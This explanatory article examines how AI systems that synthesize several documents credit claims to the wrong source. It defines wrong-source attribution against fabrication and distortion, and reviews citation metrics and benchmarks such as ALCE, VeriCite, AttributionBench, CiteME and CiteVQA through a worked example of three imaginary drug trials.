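# Misattributing claims between sources when AI systems synthesize multiple documents

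## What it means to credit a claim to the wrong source

AI systems that write an answer or a report from several documents usually add citations so that readers can see which document each statement came from. Sometimes a statement comes from one of the documents the system had, but the citation points to a different, real document. Researchers usually call this misattribution, though they do not all define it the same way.

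Suppose a system has the reports of three clinical trials of the same blood-pressure drug. Trial A finds that the drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) in 400 adults. Trial B finds a fall of 5 mmHg in 60 patients over 75. Trial C reports dizziness in 8% of patients. A doctor asks for a summary, and the system writes that the trial in patients over 75 found a fall of 12 mmHg, citing trial B.

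That sentence is false, though someone who searched the three reports for each of its elements separately would find them all. Trial B tested this drug in patients over 75 and found a fall in blood pressure, and the citation leads to its report, but the fall was 5 mmHg. The 12 mmHg comes from the report of trial A, and no report pairs that figure with patients over 75. These trials are imaginary, but *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, found the same pattern in real cases, where 47 of 53 unsupported numerical claims were real values from the wrong place.

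A *source* is a document, or an identified record such as the result file of one experiment, that the system received or retrieved and can cite. A *claim* is a statement in the system's text that someone can check against a source, usually a sentence or part of one. An *attribution* is the link between the two, made with a citation marker or by naming the source in the text. A source *supports* a claim if a careful reader of that source alone would accept the claim as stated there. *Wrong-source attribution* means crediting a claim to a source that does not support it when another source available to the system does. This differs from fabrication, where no available source contains the claim, and from distortion, where the system credits the right source with an altered claim.

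Applying the definition requires separating the attribution from the claim. In the example, the words "the trial in patients over 75" name the source, as does the marker. The rest is the claim that the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg, which trial A supports and trial B does not. But if the system had written "in patients over 75, the drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg", the age group would have been part of the claim, and none of the trials would support all of it. A strict checker would have to call it a fabrication, even if the same mistake had produced it.

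Readers use a claim's source to judge how far to trust the claim and to whom it applies, so crediting the wrong source changes both judgments. A doctor with an 80-year-old patient now believes that a trial in people of that age found a fall of 12 mmHg, more than twice what it did find, and may prescribe the drug expecting that effect. The 12 mmHg result came from 400 adults but now seems to come from 60 patients, so a reader who cares about sample size will trust it less than they should as a finding about adults. The summary also omits the 5 mmHg result, which was the only sign in the three reports that the drug might work less well in older people.

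### How documents go in and citations come out

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and extends it one token at a time. To give the model several documents, a system pastes them one after another into that sequence, the model's *context*, usually with a label in front of each. The three trial reports might go in as Document 1, Document 2 and Document 3, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model can use the labels to tell the documents apart, but the 12 from trial A and the 5 from trial B are both earlier tokens in the same text, and either is available when the model writes a number.

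People make a similar mistake, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. In *Who Said What?*, Hanway, Akehurst and colleagues (2024) had 102 people watch five mock witnesses describe the same crime. On average, participants got 77% to 83% of the details right, depending on whether they also had to think up questions, but they got both the detail and the witness right only 34% to 38% of the time. This is an analogy, not an explanation, because a model has the source labels in its context. Human memories carry no such labels, according to the theory that Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested in *Monitoring what is real*, so people have to infer where their memories came from.

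A user can paste the documents in by hand, but more often the system fetches them through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search program finds the passages in a collection that best match the user's question and adds them to the context, and the model writes its answer from them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that retrieval before writing was the most common approach, at 58% of those that draw on outside documents. They also point out that standard RAG does not produce citations by itself. The developer has to add something that links the answer back to the retrieved passages.

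AI models are often instructed to write citation markers as they answer. OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the steps. The developer gives each document or passage a source ID, such as "block1", and places it beside the text in the prompt. The developer also instructs the model to put a marker containing the right ID after each sentence that needs one. The model writes the markers as part of its answer, and an ordinary program then finds them, looks up the IDs and turns them into links.

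The guide's sample code for that last step checks that the marker and the ID have the right form, but does not compare the sentence with the passage. If the model writes the ID of trial B where the ID of trial A belongs, the marker passes the check, the link works, and a reader who clicks on it finds a real report, but of the wrong trial. The suggested prompt tells the model to cite only sources that directly support the text, but the model may not follow that rule. By default, OpenAI's web search tool returns answers with inline citations, each giving the address and title of a page and the exact stretch of the answer it belongs to, so a wrong link looks as precise as a right one.

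In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied how a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, begins a citation. In one of their prompts, the only document is the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the question asks for the capital, and the instructions tell the model to add [1] after anything it takes from the document. After "Kampala", the next token can be an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence. The model gives each a score, and van Dort and Heuss used the difference between the two to measure how far the model leans towards citing. With three trial reports in the context, the model also has to write a number after the bracket, which it generates like any other token. According to *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), the part of the model that generates text "produces tokens, not citations", and the model keeps no map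 from its own words back to the documents behind them.

The model could have made the error about the blood-pressure drug in two ways. It may have started a sentence about trial B and filled in the wrong number, or it may have been reporting trial A's result and named the wrong trial. Nobody can tell from the finished sentence which happened.

Other systems write the answer first and look for sources afterwards, but they can still credit a claim to the wrong source. A search for a source to cite for a sentence about this drug in patients over 75 would very likely return trial B, which covers that subject but contradicts the sentence. *ReCite* (2026) makes the general point that a paper on the right topic may not support the claim. It treats invented papers as a problem that retrieval has largely solved, because a search of a real database returns only papers that exist, but it considers the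 citing of real papers for claims they do not support to be an open problem. It uses "misattribution" for every case in which a real paper is cited for a claim it does not support, whether or not another source supports the claim, so the term is broader than wrong-source attribution.

A *deep research system* searches and reads repeatedly before it delivers a report. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the system breaks a question into smaller queries, gathers and filters material, keeps and prunes notes, and writes a long answer with citations. The paper contrasts this with standard RAG, which follows a fixed sequence and typically ends in a short answer. Several model agents often share the work. In the open-source systems that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examines, a searcher condenses the pages that a search engine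 returns, a researcher writes notes with citations from the condensed versions, and an orchestrator assembles the final report.

The model that writes the sentence about the trials may therefore never have had the trial reports in its context. It may have had only a note from another agent, such as "lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg, less in patients over 75", followed by two citation markers with no indication of which half each one supports. Hirsch and colleagues compare the process to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can get corrupted.

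### What counts as support

This field's notion of support goes back to a standard called "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), first circulated by a team at Google. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines it for a sentence *s* that a system produces with a pointer to *P*, one or more parts of a body of documents. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to *P*, *s*", reading *s* as of a given time. The time matters because a sentence like "the latest trial found 5 mmHg" can be right one year and wrong the next. For example, a reader of trial A would affirm "According to trial A, the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg", but a reader of trial B would reject the same claim if it were credited to trial B.

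Most sentences depend on earlier ones for their meaning. If the system writes "It found a fall of 12 mmHg", nobody can apply the test without knowing which trial "it" refers to, and in a text about several similar trials that can be the only thing in doubt. Rashkin and colleagues therefore apply the test to an *explicature*, a paraphrase that keeps the sentence's meaning when read out of context. In their example, a chatbot discussing George Harrison's first solo album replies that "he was 25 years old". The explicature is that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the month of the album's release supports this, even though it doesn't state his age.

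Support can thus involve a step of reasoning, and it can come from more than one document. "Trials A and B enrolled 460 people between them" follows from the two reports together but from neither alone. This is why measures such as citation recall are based on whether all the sources cited for a claim support it as a group.

In other respects the test is strict. Annotators in the study first decided, without seeing the source, whether they could understand the sentence, and then whether the source supported *all* of the information in it. A sentence failed if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context, or changed even a slight detail. So "trial B found that the drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg" might fail even when checked against trial B, because it omits that every patient was over 75. Readers can disagree about whether such an omission is important. Rashkin and colleagues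 expected many edge cases, so they had five people judge each example.

AIS does not measure truth or the quality of the source. The statement "According to trial A, the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg" passes even if trial A was badly run. A true claim can also fail. If a fourth trial, which the system never received, found a fall of 12 mmHg in patients over 75, the doctor's belief about the drug would be true, but the citation of trial B would still be wrong.

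AIS also does not distinguish wrong-source attribution from invention, because it compares a sentence only with the source the system cited. If the system had credited trial B with a fall of 20 mmHg, a figure in none of the reports, the claim would have been rated "not attributable", just as the 12 mmHg claim was. To discover that 12 mmHg is a real result from another trial, someone has to check the claim against trials A and C as well.

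Whether a source supports a claim also doesn't depend on how the model produced the claim. Suppose the model learned in training that the drug lowers blood pressure by 12 mmHg, wrote that from memory, and cited trial A because it was available. Trial A supports the claim, so the citation passes the AIS test. In van Dort and Heuss's terms, the citation is correct but not *faithful*, because the model did not use the document to construct the answer. A reader can check whether a source supports a claim by comparing the two texts. It is harder to establish whether the model used that source, since it can produce identical text either way, and van Dort and Heuss argue that finding out requires looking inside the model.

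## Telling a wrong-source claim from other citation errors

Four questions, asked in this order, are enough to classify most claims:

1. Does the cited source exist? If not, the reference is a fabrication.
2. Does the cited source support the claim? If so, the citation is correct.
3. If it does not, does another source that the system had support the claim? If so, this is wrong-source attribution. If not, the claim is a distortion when it is recognisably an altered version of something in the cited source, and otherwise a fabrication.
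4. Where another source does support the claim, what crossed over: a whole finding, a number, a population, a named entity, a speaker's words, or only the link?

Here are four sentences that a system might write about the three blood-pressure trials, of which only trial C reported on side effects:

| Sentence | Report cited | Does that report support it? | Does another report? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
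| Dizziness occurred in 8% of patients. | Trial C | Yes | No need to check | Correct |
| Dizziness occurred in 8% of patients. | Trial A | No | Yes, trial C | Wrong source |
| Most patients became dizzy. | Trial C | No | No | Distortion |
| Headaches occurred in 15% of patients. | Trial C | No | No | Fabrication |

The correct sentence and the wrong-source sentence are identical, so nobody can tell them apart without opening a report. To tell the wrong-source sentence from the invented headaches, a reader has to check the other reports as well.

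It can be hard to say whether a cited source exists, because a reference may be partly right. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an analysis in which Ansari (2026) examined 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and classed 66 as total fabrications and 27 as references with only some details corrupted. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare a reference's title, authors, venue, year and identifier with published records, and call it fake if any of these is inconsistent, allowing for small differences such as those between a preprint and its published version. That rule suits someone cleaning up a bibliography, but for sorting claims it makes more sense to treat a source as existing if the details clearly identify one real document, and to note the faulty details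 separately. An invented reference can also be attached to a real finding, so it is still worth searching the other sources for that finding.

Many evaluations never make that search. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) scored 761,495 citations from ten AI search systems by comparing each citing sentence with the page it cited. They found that 42.3% of gpt-5's citations failed this comparison and concluded that it "frequently fabricates" the content of its sources. Some of those claims may have come from other pages gpt-5 had retrieved, which the comparison could not detect, so "not supported by the cited page" would be a safer label.

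### What can cross over

The correction depends on which part of the claim was misattributed, so that part is worth recording. If the summary attributes trial C's 8% rate of dizziness to trial A, the whole finding is misattributed, and changing the citation to trial C fixes it. If the summary says that the trial in patients over 75 found a fall of 12 mmHg, only the number is from the wrong trial. Changing the citation to trial A would leave a sentence that still describes trial B, so the writer has to replace the 12 with a 5. A population can also come from the wrong trial, as when the summary describes trial A as a study of 60 patients over 75.

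The least harmful case is correctly stating that trial A found a fall of 12 mmHg but linking to trial B. The link is wrong, but the reader still attributes the result to the right trial.

Named entities can lead to errors when two sources share a name, or when a summary credits one drug with another's results. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed citations from passages and trained a small language model to find the missing papers. One passage described AdaFuse as a method for detecting body joints from several camera views. Before training, the model's search results included the right paper, but it chose a different paper about action recognition that was also called AdaFuse.

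Documents that quote more than one person need an extra rule. Suppose a news article quotes one doctor who recommends a drug and another who advises against it, and the summary swaps their views. The citation links to the right article, and no other document supports the swapped sentence, so a checker using the four questions would classify the error as a distortion. To catch it as a wrong-source error, the checker has to treat each person's quoted words as a separate source.

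### Where existing error categories fall short

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriCite, a dataset with much finer categories than "supported" and "unsupported". Each of its 1,453 items pairs a sentence that cites a scientific paper with a passage from that paper. The citation is correct in 504 items, and the other 949 fall into nine categories of error. Liu and colleagues compared each sentence only with its paired passage. The last column below, which is not part of their scheme, gives what a checker might find by looking in other sources too.

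| Category | How the sentence departs from the passage | Items | What may have crossed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | Nothing in the passage supports it | 431 | A whole finding |
| Entity Error | A name, place or other specific term differs | 116 | A named entity or population |
| Opposite | It reverses the finding | 92 | A finding from a source that disagrees |
| Numeric Error | A key number differs | 85 | A number |
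| Over-Generalization | It is broader than the finding | 74 | Usually nothing (distortion) |
| Over-Specific | It is narrower than the finding | 61 | Usually nothing (distortion) |
| Tortured Phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | 47 | Nothing (distortion) |
| Partial Evidence | The passage supports only part of it | 25 | The unsupported part |
| Other | Anything else | 18 | Depends on the case |

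No category means "wrong source", so a number from another trial and an invented one would both be labelled Numeric Error. Searching the other sources is most likely to find support for claims labelled No Evidence, Entity Error, Opposite, Numeric Error or Partial Evidence.

The errors in VeriCite are deliberate. For part of the dataset, two natural language processing (NLP) researchers took distorted citations from an earlier dataset, categorized each and explained what was wrong with it. For the rest, annotators turned questions and answers about NLP papers into correct citations, then altered them to fit the categories. The counts therefore don't show how common each error is in real writing, although Liu and colleagues found published examples of every category except Other.

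People could apply the categories fairly consistently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.76 on 15 items sampled from the earlier dataset and 0.63 on 49 of the newly altered items.

Liu and colleagues then gave eight language models the same pairs, along with the category definitions. With reasoning switched on, the models scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 at telling correct citations from incorrect ones, but only between 47 and 60 at naming the category. These scores are macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. Qwen-3.5 scored highest at naming the category, with 60.1, followed by GPT-6.1-sol with 59.1.

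The models were very good at recognising No Evidence, with scores of 0.92 to 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fairly good at Numeric Error (0.73 to 0.87). They were much worse at Entity Error (0.39 to 0.55) and Partial Evidence (0.19 to 0.43). So a model checking citations should detect when a whole finding is missing from the cited source, but may misdescribe the problem when only a name or half a sentence comes from another source.

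Some of the mistakes came from leniency. Claude-Sonnet-5.5 worked out that a dataset had 278 more annotations than its predecessor, but accepted a claim of 300 as "a reasonable approximation". That tolerance would be risky in a summary of several similar trials, where a number that is nearly right may be another trial's result.

### Hard cases

Suppose the system also has a review article, which reports that trial A found a fall of 12 mmHg. If the summary cites the review for that figure, the citation is correct, because the review supports the claim. But if the summary presents the fall as the review's own measurement, that is wrong-source attribution, because the measurement came from trial A.

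People also misattribute claims between sources. In *Incorrect Citations Give Unfair Credit to Review Authors in Ecology Journals*, Teixeira, Thomaz and colleagues (2013) checked 334 citations of review articles. They judged 15% to be misinterpretations and another 22% to be "lazy", meaning that the citing article credited the review with an idea the review had taken from another paper. (The abstract swaps the two percentages.) One lazy citation credited a review by Rose and Caron with showing that phytoplankton blooms can occur where extreme cold lasts all year, but the review credits an earlier paper for this.

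Researchers disagree about whether to count such citations as errors. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, found that some of the studies they reviewed counted them and others did not, and argue that it depends on whether the cited review is accurate. Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, label them separately as a minor error, but grouped them with accurate citations when training software to detect errors. A checker could similarly pass the citation but mark it as second-hand. If the original study was available, the writer should cite that instead.

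Second-hand citation can also produce a real wrong-source error. Some psychologists combine speed and accuracy in one score by dividing a person's average response time by their proportion of correct answers. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026) found in *Telephone Games* that 19 papers in 2023 alone cited a 1978 chapter by Townsend and Ashby for this kind of measure. The formula is in Townsend and Ashby's 1983 book, not the chapter, so crediting it to the chapter is a wrong-source error. But the book uses the formula only as an illustration, so the claim that Townsend and Ashby recommended it is a distortion even when the book is cited.

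Sometimes two sources both support a claim, and then either citation is correct. Tests that score a system on whether it picks the paper the original author cited can therefore mark a correct answer wrong. For ATTRICITE, reviewers examined 100 passages from computer science papers and found a plausible alternative source for 15 of them. They also judged that the author's own citation directly supported the claim in only 68 passages and just gave background in 20, so matching the author's choice doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they use the author's choice as a proxy.

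An earlier paper from the same group, *CiteGuard* (2025), shows how much this can change a score. Choi, Guo and colleagues asked annotators to accept an alternative citation if it gave evidence at least as strong as the original's. Using GPT-4o, their tool chose the originally cited paper in 45.1% of cases, but it chose a paper the annotators accepted in 62.9%. For a sentence about behavioural cloning, a way of training a system to imitate recorded actions, the annotators accepted both the original 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle and the tool's suggestion, a 2001 paper on the method itself. Some sentences, though, have only one suitable source. A sentence saying that the model Zephyr-7B-Beta is a version of Mistral-7B needs the paper that introduced Zephyr.

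A summary may also present one source's result as if several shared it. Suppose it says "the trials report dizziness in 8% of patients" and cites trials A, B and C, but only trial C reports that figure. A checker who only looks for the figure somewhere in the cited reports will miss the error. Checking each report separately shows that trial C supports the figure and that the citations of trials A and B are wrong-source attributions. If the summary cites only trial C but says "researchers agree" on the 8%, the claim of agreement doesn't come from another source, so the error is a distortion. The closest VeriCite label is Over-Generalization.

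When a sentence ends in a long string of citations, it can be impossible to tell what each one is meant to support. Sarol and colleagues labeled this ambiguity as a separate error and found it in 417 of the 3,063 biomedical citations they examined, more than any other kind of error. A checker can still test each source against the whole sentence, but should record the intended attribution as unclear.

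A summary can present someone's opinion as fact. Suppose the report of trial C quotes an investigator who suspects that the dizziness passes within a week, and the summary says that it does, citing trial C. The citation points to the right source, but the claim is stronger than anything in it, so this is a distortion unless another source established the fact. A summary can also turn a source's description of a practice into a recommendation. Liu and colleagues give the example of a study that counted the number of focus groups that researchers had used. Its authors later checked 205 articles that cited it and found that 50.7% treated such descriptive information as a recommendation.

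The last difficulty is a sentence that combines two sources under one citation marker. Suppose a report says "In patients over 75 the drug lowered blood pressure by 5 mmHg, and in another trial 8% of patients became dizzy" and cites only trial B. Trial B supports the first claim, but the second comes from trial C. The two claims need separate verdicts, because a checker who gives the whole sentence one verdict will either miss the error or reject a correct result. The claim "8% of patients over 75 became dizzy" can't be split this way, because it applies trial C's rate to trial B's population. A strict checker has to call it a fabrication, since neither trial supports it, but should note where each part came from so the writer knows what to fix.

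Some claims legitimately combine information from more than one source. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) give the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, so the answer needs both. If a system gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup, the citation is incomplete, and the checker should add the missing document rather than replace the cited one. Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models, which tended to cite the document containing the answer and miss the one that linked it to the question. Before calling a claim wrong-source or invented, the checker should therefore also test whether the cited source supports it when combined with another.

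## Measuring the error: metrics, benchmarks and a worked example

Many evaluations of AI citations use two scores, citation recall and citation precision. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) defined both in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* for the benchmark ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In ALCE, a system gets a question and a large collection of text divided into 100-word passages. It retrieves some passages and writes an answer in which each sentence can cite up to three of them.

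Both scores need a verifier φ, which returns 1 if a text supports a claim and 0 if it doesn't. Gao and colleagues used TRUE, a model trained for natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a statement follows from a text.

A sentence has a recall of 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ(all its cited passages joined, sentence) = 1. Otherwise its recall is 0.

A citation is *irrelevant* if both of these conditions hold:

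- φ(the cited passage alone, sentence) = 0
- φ(the sentence's other cited passages joined together, sentence) = 1

A citation has a precision of 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Without the rule that the sentence must have a recall of 1, a lone wrong citation would count as precise. Removing it would leave nothing that supports the sentence, so it would not meet the second condition for being irrelevant. The definition also allows redundant citations, because people often cite several sources for an important claim such as medical advice. If two passages each support the whole sentence, both citations are precise.

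### Four sentences, scored by hand

Suppose a system had the reports of the three blood-pressure trials and wrote these sentences:

| | Sentence | Cites | Recall | Precise citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Researchers tested the drug in 400 adults. | A | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| S2 | The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg. | B | 0 | 0 of 1 |
| S3 | The drug lowered blood pressure by more than 10 mmHg. | A, C | 1 | 1 of 2 |
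| S4 | Headaches occurred in 15% of patients. | C | 0 | 0 of 1 |

S1 is correct. S2 is true of trial A, but trial B found a fall of 5 mmHg. S4 is invented.

S3 has a recall of 1 because reports A and C together support it. The citation of A is precise because A alone supports the sentence. The citation of C is irrelevant because C has no blood-pressure result, so it doesn't support the sentence, and A still does when C is removed.

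Two of the four sentences have a recall of 1, so citation recall is 50%. Two of the five citations are precise, so citation precision is 40%.

S2 and S4 get the same scores, although S2 needs a new citation and S4 should be deleted. A system that attached every real finding to the wrong report would score the same as one that invented every finding.

The system could also hide the error in S2 by citing all three reports after every sentence. Recall would rise to 3/4, since only S4 would still fail, while precision would fall to 3/12. Recall should therefore never be reported without precision.

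### The cross-source check

A claim fails when its cited sources do not support it. Testing each failed claim against every other source the system had separates S2 from S4. Report A supports S2, so S2 is a wrong-source attribution. Neither A nor B supports S4, so S4 is a fabrication. The *wrong-source share* is the fraction of failed claims that another source supports, which here is 1/2.

It helps to also report wrong-source errors as a share of all claims, which here is 1/4. If the system left out S4, the invented claim about headaches, the wrong-source share would rise from 1/2 to 1/1 even though the number of wrong-source errors stayed the same.

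ALCE gives a sentence without citations a recall of 0, but such a sentence should be left out of the wrong-source share because it credits no source. The check has to include sources that the system retrieved but did not cite. An evaluator who has only the finished text and its reference list will mislabel some real findings as fabrications.

The more sources the verifier checks, the more likely it is to find a false match. Suppose it wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated source-claim pairs, and the system had 50 sources. An invented claim that fails against its cited source is then checked against the other 49. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of those sources appears to support the claim is 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or about 63%. Most fabrications would look like wrong-source errors, so a person should read every match before counting it.

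The wording of a claim can also cause it to be misclassified. Suppose S2 had read "Trial B found that the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg". Report A contains nothing about what trial B found, so a careful verifier would reject the sentence against A too, and a real finding would be counted as a fabrication. The evaluator has to remove "Trial B found that" before testing the claim against other sources. Phrases that identify the source, such as "the trial in patients over 75", also have to be removed, but "in patients over 75" alone is part of the claim and should stay.

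The opposite problem arises when a claim's subject is in an earlier sentence. Suppose the system also had a trial of an older drug, trial D, whose report gives no figure for dizziness. The system writes "Patients on the older drug had more side effects. Dizziness occurred in 8%", and cites D for both sentences. Report C supports the second sentence taken alone, so the check would indicate that the citation should move to C. But trial C tested the new drug. Once the evaluator restores the subject, the claim is that dizziness occurred in 8% of patients on the older drug, which no report supports. The ordinary test against the cited source has the same weakness, since the bare sentence would have passed if the system had cited C.

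Many sentences need both changes, and the evaluator has to restore the subject before removing the source. One example is "Trial B enrolled 60 patients over 75. It found a fall of 12 mmHg." Restoring the subject of the second sentence gives "Trial B found that the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg." Removing the source then leaves "The drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg", which the evaluator can test against A. Removing "It found" first would leave "a fall of 12 mmHg", which could match a report of any fall of that size. The explicatures that Rashkin and colleagues used restore the subject but keep the source's name, so the evaluator still has to remove it.

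### How well ALCE's scores match human judgment

Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's labels with those of human annotators. The labels matched 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. When ALCE labeled a citation irrelevant, the annotators agreed only 66.1% of the time.

One reason is that φ has no output for partial support. Suppose a sentence says that the drug lowered blood pressure by 12 mmHg and that 8% of patients in another trial became dizzy. It cites trial A, trial C and a review that reports both results. The review supports the whole sentence. Trial A supports only half of it, and the other two sources fully support the sentence without A, so ALCE marks the citation of A as irrelevant. It also marks the citation of C as irrelevant for the same reason, so precision is 1/3. The study's annotators accepted citations that partly supported a fully supported sentence, so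 by their rules precision would be 3/3.

Two papers that both report "citation precision" may have measured different things, because they can use different formulas and verifiers. The choice of formula can change the results a great deal. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same systems with ALCE's measures and with a revised version. For gpt-3.5-turbo in one setting, precision was 39.5% with ALCE and 72.3% with the revision. *GenerationPrograms* (2025) used GPT-4o instead of TRUE as the verifier for long texts, which exceeded TRUE's input limit.

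Developers can also inflate the scores. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest ALCE recall. On one set of questions, this raised recall from 75.3% to 83.9% as measured by ALCE, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% as measured by annotators. Copying out the top search result and citing it gave a recall and precision of 99.4%. Gao and colleagues therefore score answers for fluency and correctness as well as citation quality.

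### What the main benchmarks measure and miss

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tests verifiers, the systems that check whether cited evidence supports a claim, rather than the systems that write answers. It combines seven datasets in which people made that judgment, and a verifier has to reproduce their judgments. After training on part of the data, GPT-3.5 scored only about 80% in macro-F1. Li and colleagues labelled more than 300 errors that GPT-3.5 made without that training. In over 66% of them, it had missed a detail such as a number or an event, or had failed to draw a needed inference. Another 26.8% arose because the human judges had seen the whole web page while the model was given only an extract.

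A verifier's performance can depend heavily on the material. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, 2026) tested eight automatic scorers on 1,610 AttributionBench examples from four datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a random supported claim above a random unsupported one; guessing gives 0.5. One NLI model scored 0.90 on a dataset of short claims but 0.53 on one of long answers. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts, scored 0.91 on the long answers. None of the eight stayed close to the best scorer on all four datasets, so anyone choosing a verifier should first test it on a sample of their own texts.

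Like the AIS test, AttributionBench pairs each claim only with its own cited evidence, so it can't separate wrong-source claims from invented ones. By default the verifier also doesn't receive the surrounding answer, so it can't use that context to fill in a claim's missing subject. Adding the question and the full answer didn't help GPT-3.5 and sometimes made it worse, which is a reason to rewrite the claim to include its subject instead. The benchmark *CiteEval* (2025) seems closer to a cross-source check because, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), it assesses citations against everything the system retrieved.

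*CiteME* (Press, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether systems can find the source of a correct sentence. It uses 130 excerpts from machine learning papers, each with its citation removed. Each excerpt had to point to one paper without naming its authors or giving away its title, and only about a fifth of the excerpts sampled from four older datasets met these standards. The researchers also dropped another 124 excerpts for which GPT-4o could identify the cited paper from memory. Human experts, with at most two minutes per excerpt, found the right paper 69.7% of the time, compared with 35.3% for GPT-4o with a search tool.

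In half of the failures that Press and colleagues examined, the system had misunderstood the excerpt. For example, one excerpt described how Reed and colleagues used a "conditional GAN", a type of image generator, to generate images from text. The missing citation was for the conditional GAN, but the system included Reed's name and project in its search.

Scores have since risen. Choi and colleagues reached 68.1% on CiteME with CiteGuard, using better search tools and the model DeepSeek-R1. In September 2026, Choi and colleagues published results on a similar test of 299 excerpts from 2025 papers, where Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0% and GPT-5.4-mini 63.7%. That test may be easier, because it includes only excerpts whose own words could bring up the right paper in a search. Searching for an excerpt's first eight content words and taking the top result found the right paper 35.5% of the time. Claude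 Haiku 4.5 scored lower, at 32.8%, but 154 of its 299 runs ended in an error. In the 145 runs where it chose a paper, it was right about two-thirds of the time.

The newer test also separates failing to find the right paper from failing to choose it once found. Suppose a system's searches bring up the right paper for 80 of 100 excerpts, and it then chooses that paper for 60 of them. Its retrieval recall is 80%, its selection accuracy is 60/80, or 75%, and its overall accuracy is the product, 60%. Only the 20 selection failures resemble wrong-source attribution, because the system had the right paper but credited another. But neither test measures how often a system misattributes claims in its own writing.

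*Summary of a Haystack*, which Laban, Fabbri and colleagues published in 2024, tests a system's own writing. They generated collections of about 100 documents and planted each finding in several of them, so they knew which documents a summary should cite for each finding and could score coverage and citations separately. If a summary states a planted finding correctly but cites only documents that don't contain it, the error is a wrong-source attribution. The drawback is that the documents are artificial.

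The measured error rate also depends on what a benchmark treats as one source. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of the studies they surveyed cite whole documents and 40% cite paragraphs. If a system cites page 7 of a report for a figure on page 12, the citation is correct at document level but wrong at page level.

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) works at an even finer level. It has 1,897 questions, written with the help of AI models, about 711 PDFs that average 41 pages. The tested model receives images of the pages and has to answer each question and draw a box around each piece of evidence. Under the strict score, the model gets credit for a question only if both the answer and the evidence pass. The answer passes if a model judge rates it at least 4 out of 5. The evidence passes if the judge rates its relevance at least 4 out of 5, or if the boxes match at least 60% of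 the crucial evidence.

Of the 20 models tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview had the best strict score, 76.0 out of 100. The other models in this table show how far answers and citations can diverge:

| Model | Answer score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5 |

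The answer score is an average grade and the strict score is a percentage of questions, so subtracting one from the other does not give the exact share of right answers with wrong evidence. Citing the wrong page or element accounted for 35% to 52% of failures, depending on the model, while badly drawn boxes accounted for only 1% to 5%. The rest were wrong answers.

Giving the right answer but citing the wrong evidence resembles wrong-source attribution, except that the source is a region of a page. The documents contain the answer, and Ma and colleagues discarded questions that one model could answer without them. But some of the models they tested may have known more than that model, so they could have answered some questions from memory.

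### When the same fact appears in several places

Some benchmarks list one correct source for each fact and count every other citation as wrong, even if the cited passage also states the fact. In *One Fact, Many Places* (October 2026), Yuan, Yao and colleagues measured how often this could happen in long documents with charts and tables. They looked for copies of the required facts outside the listed evidence, such as a sentence that repeats a value from a chart. They found exact copies for 19.5% of the questions in a sample from one benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc. In another, MMDocRAG, 28% of questions had a passage outside the listed evidence that supplied a required fact by itself. Claude, an AI model, did the original search. Two people rechecked some of its work and found copies it had missed, and the corrected rates are about a third for both benchmarks.

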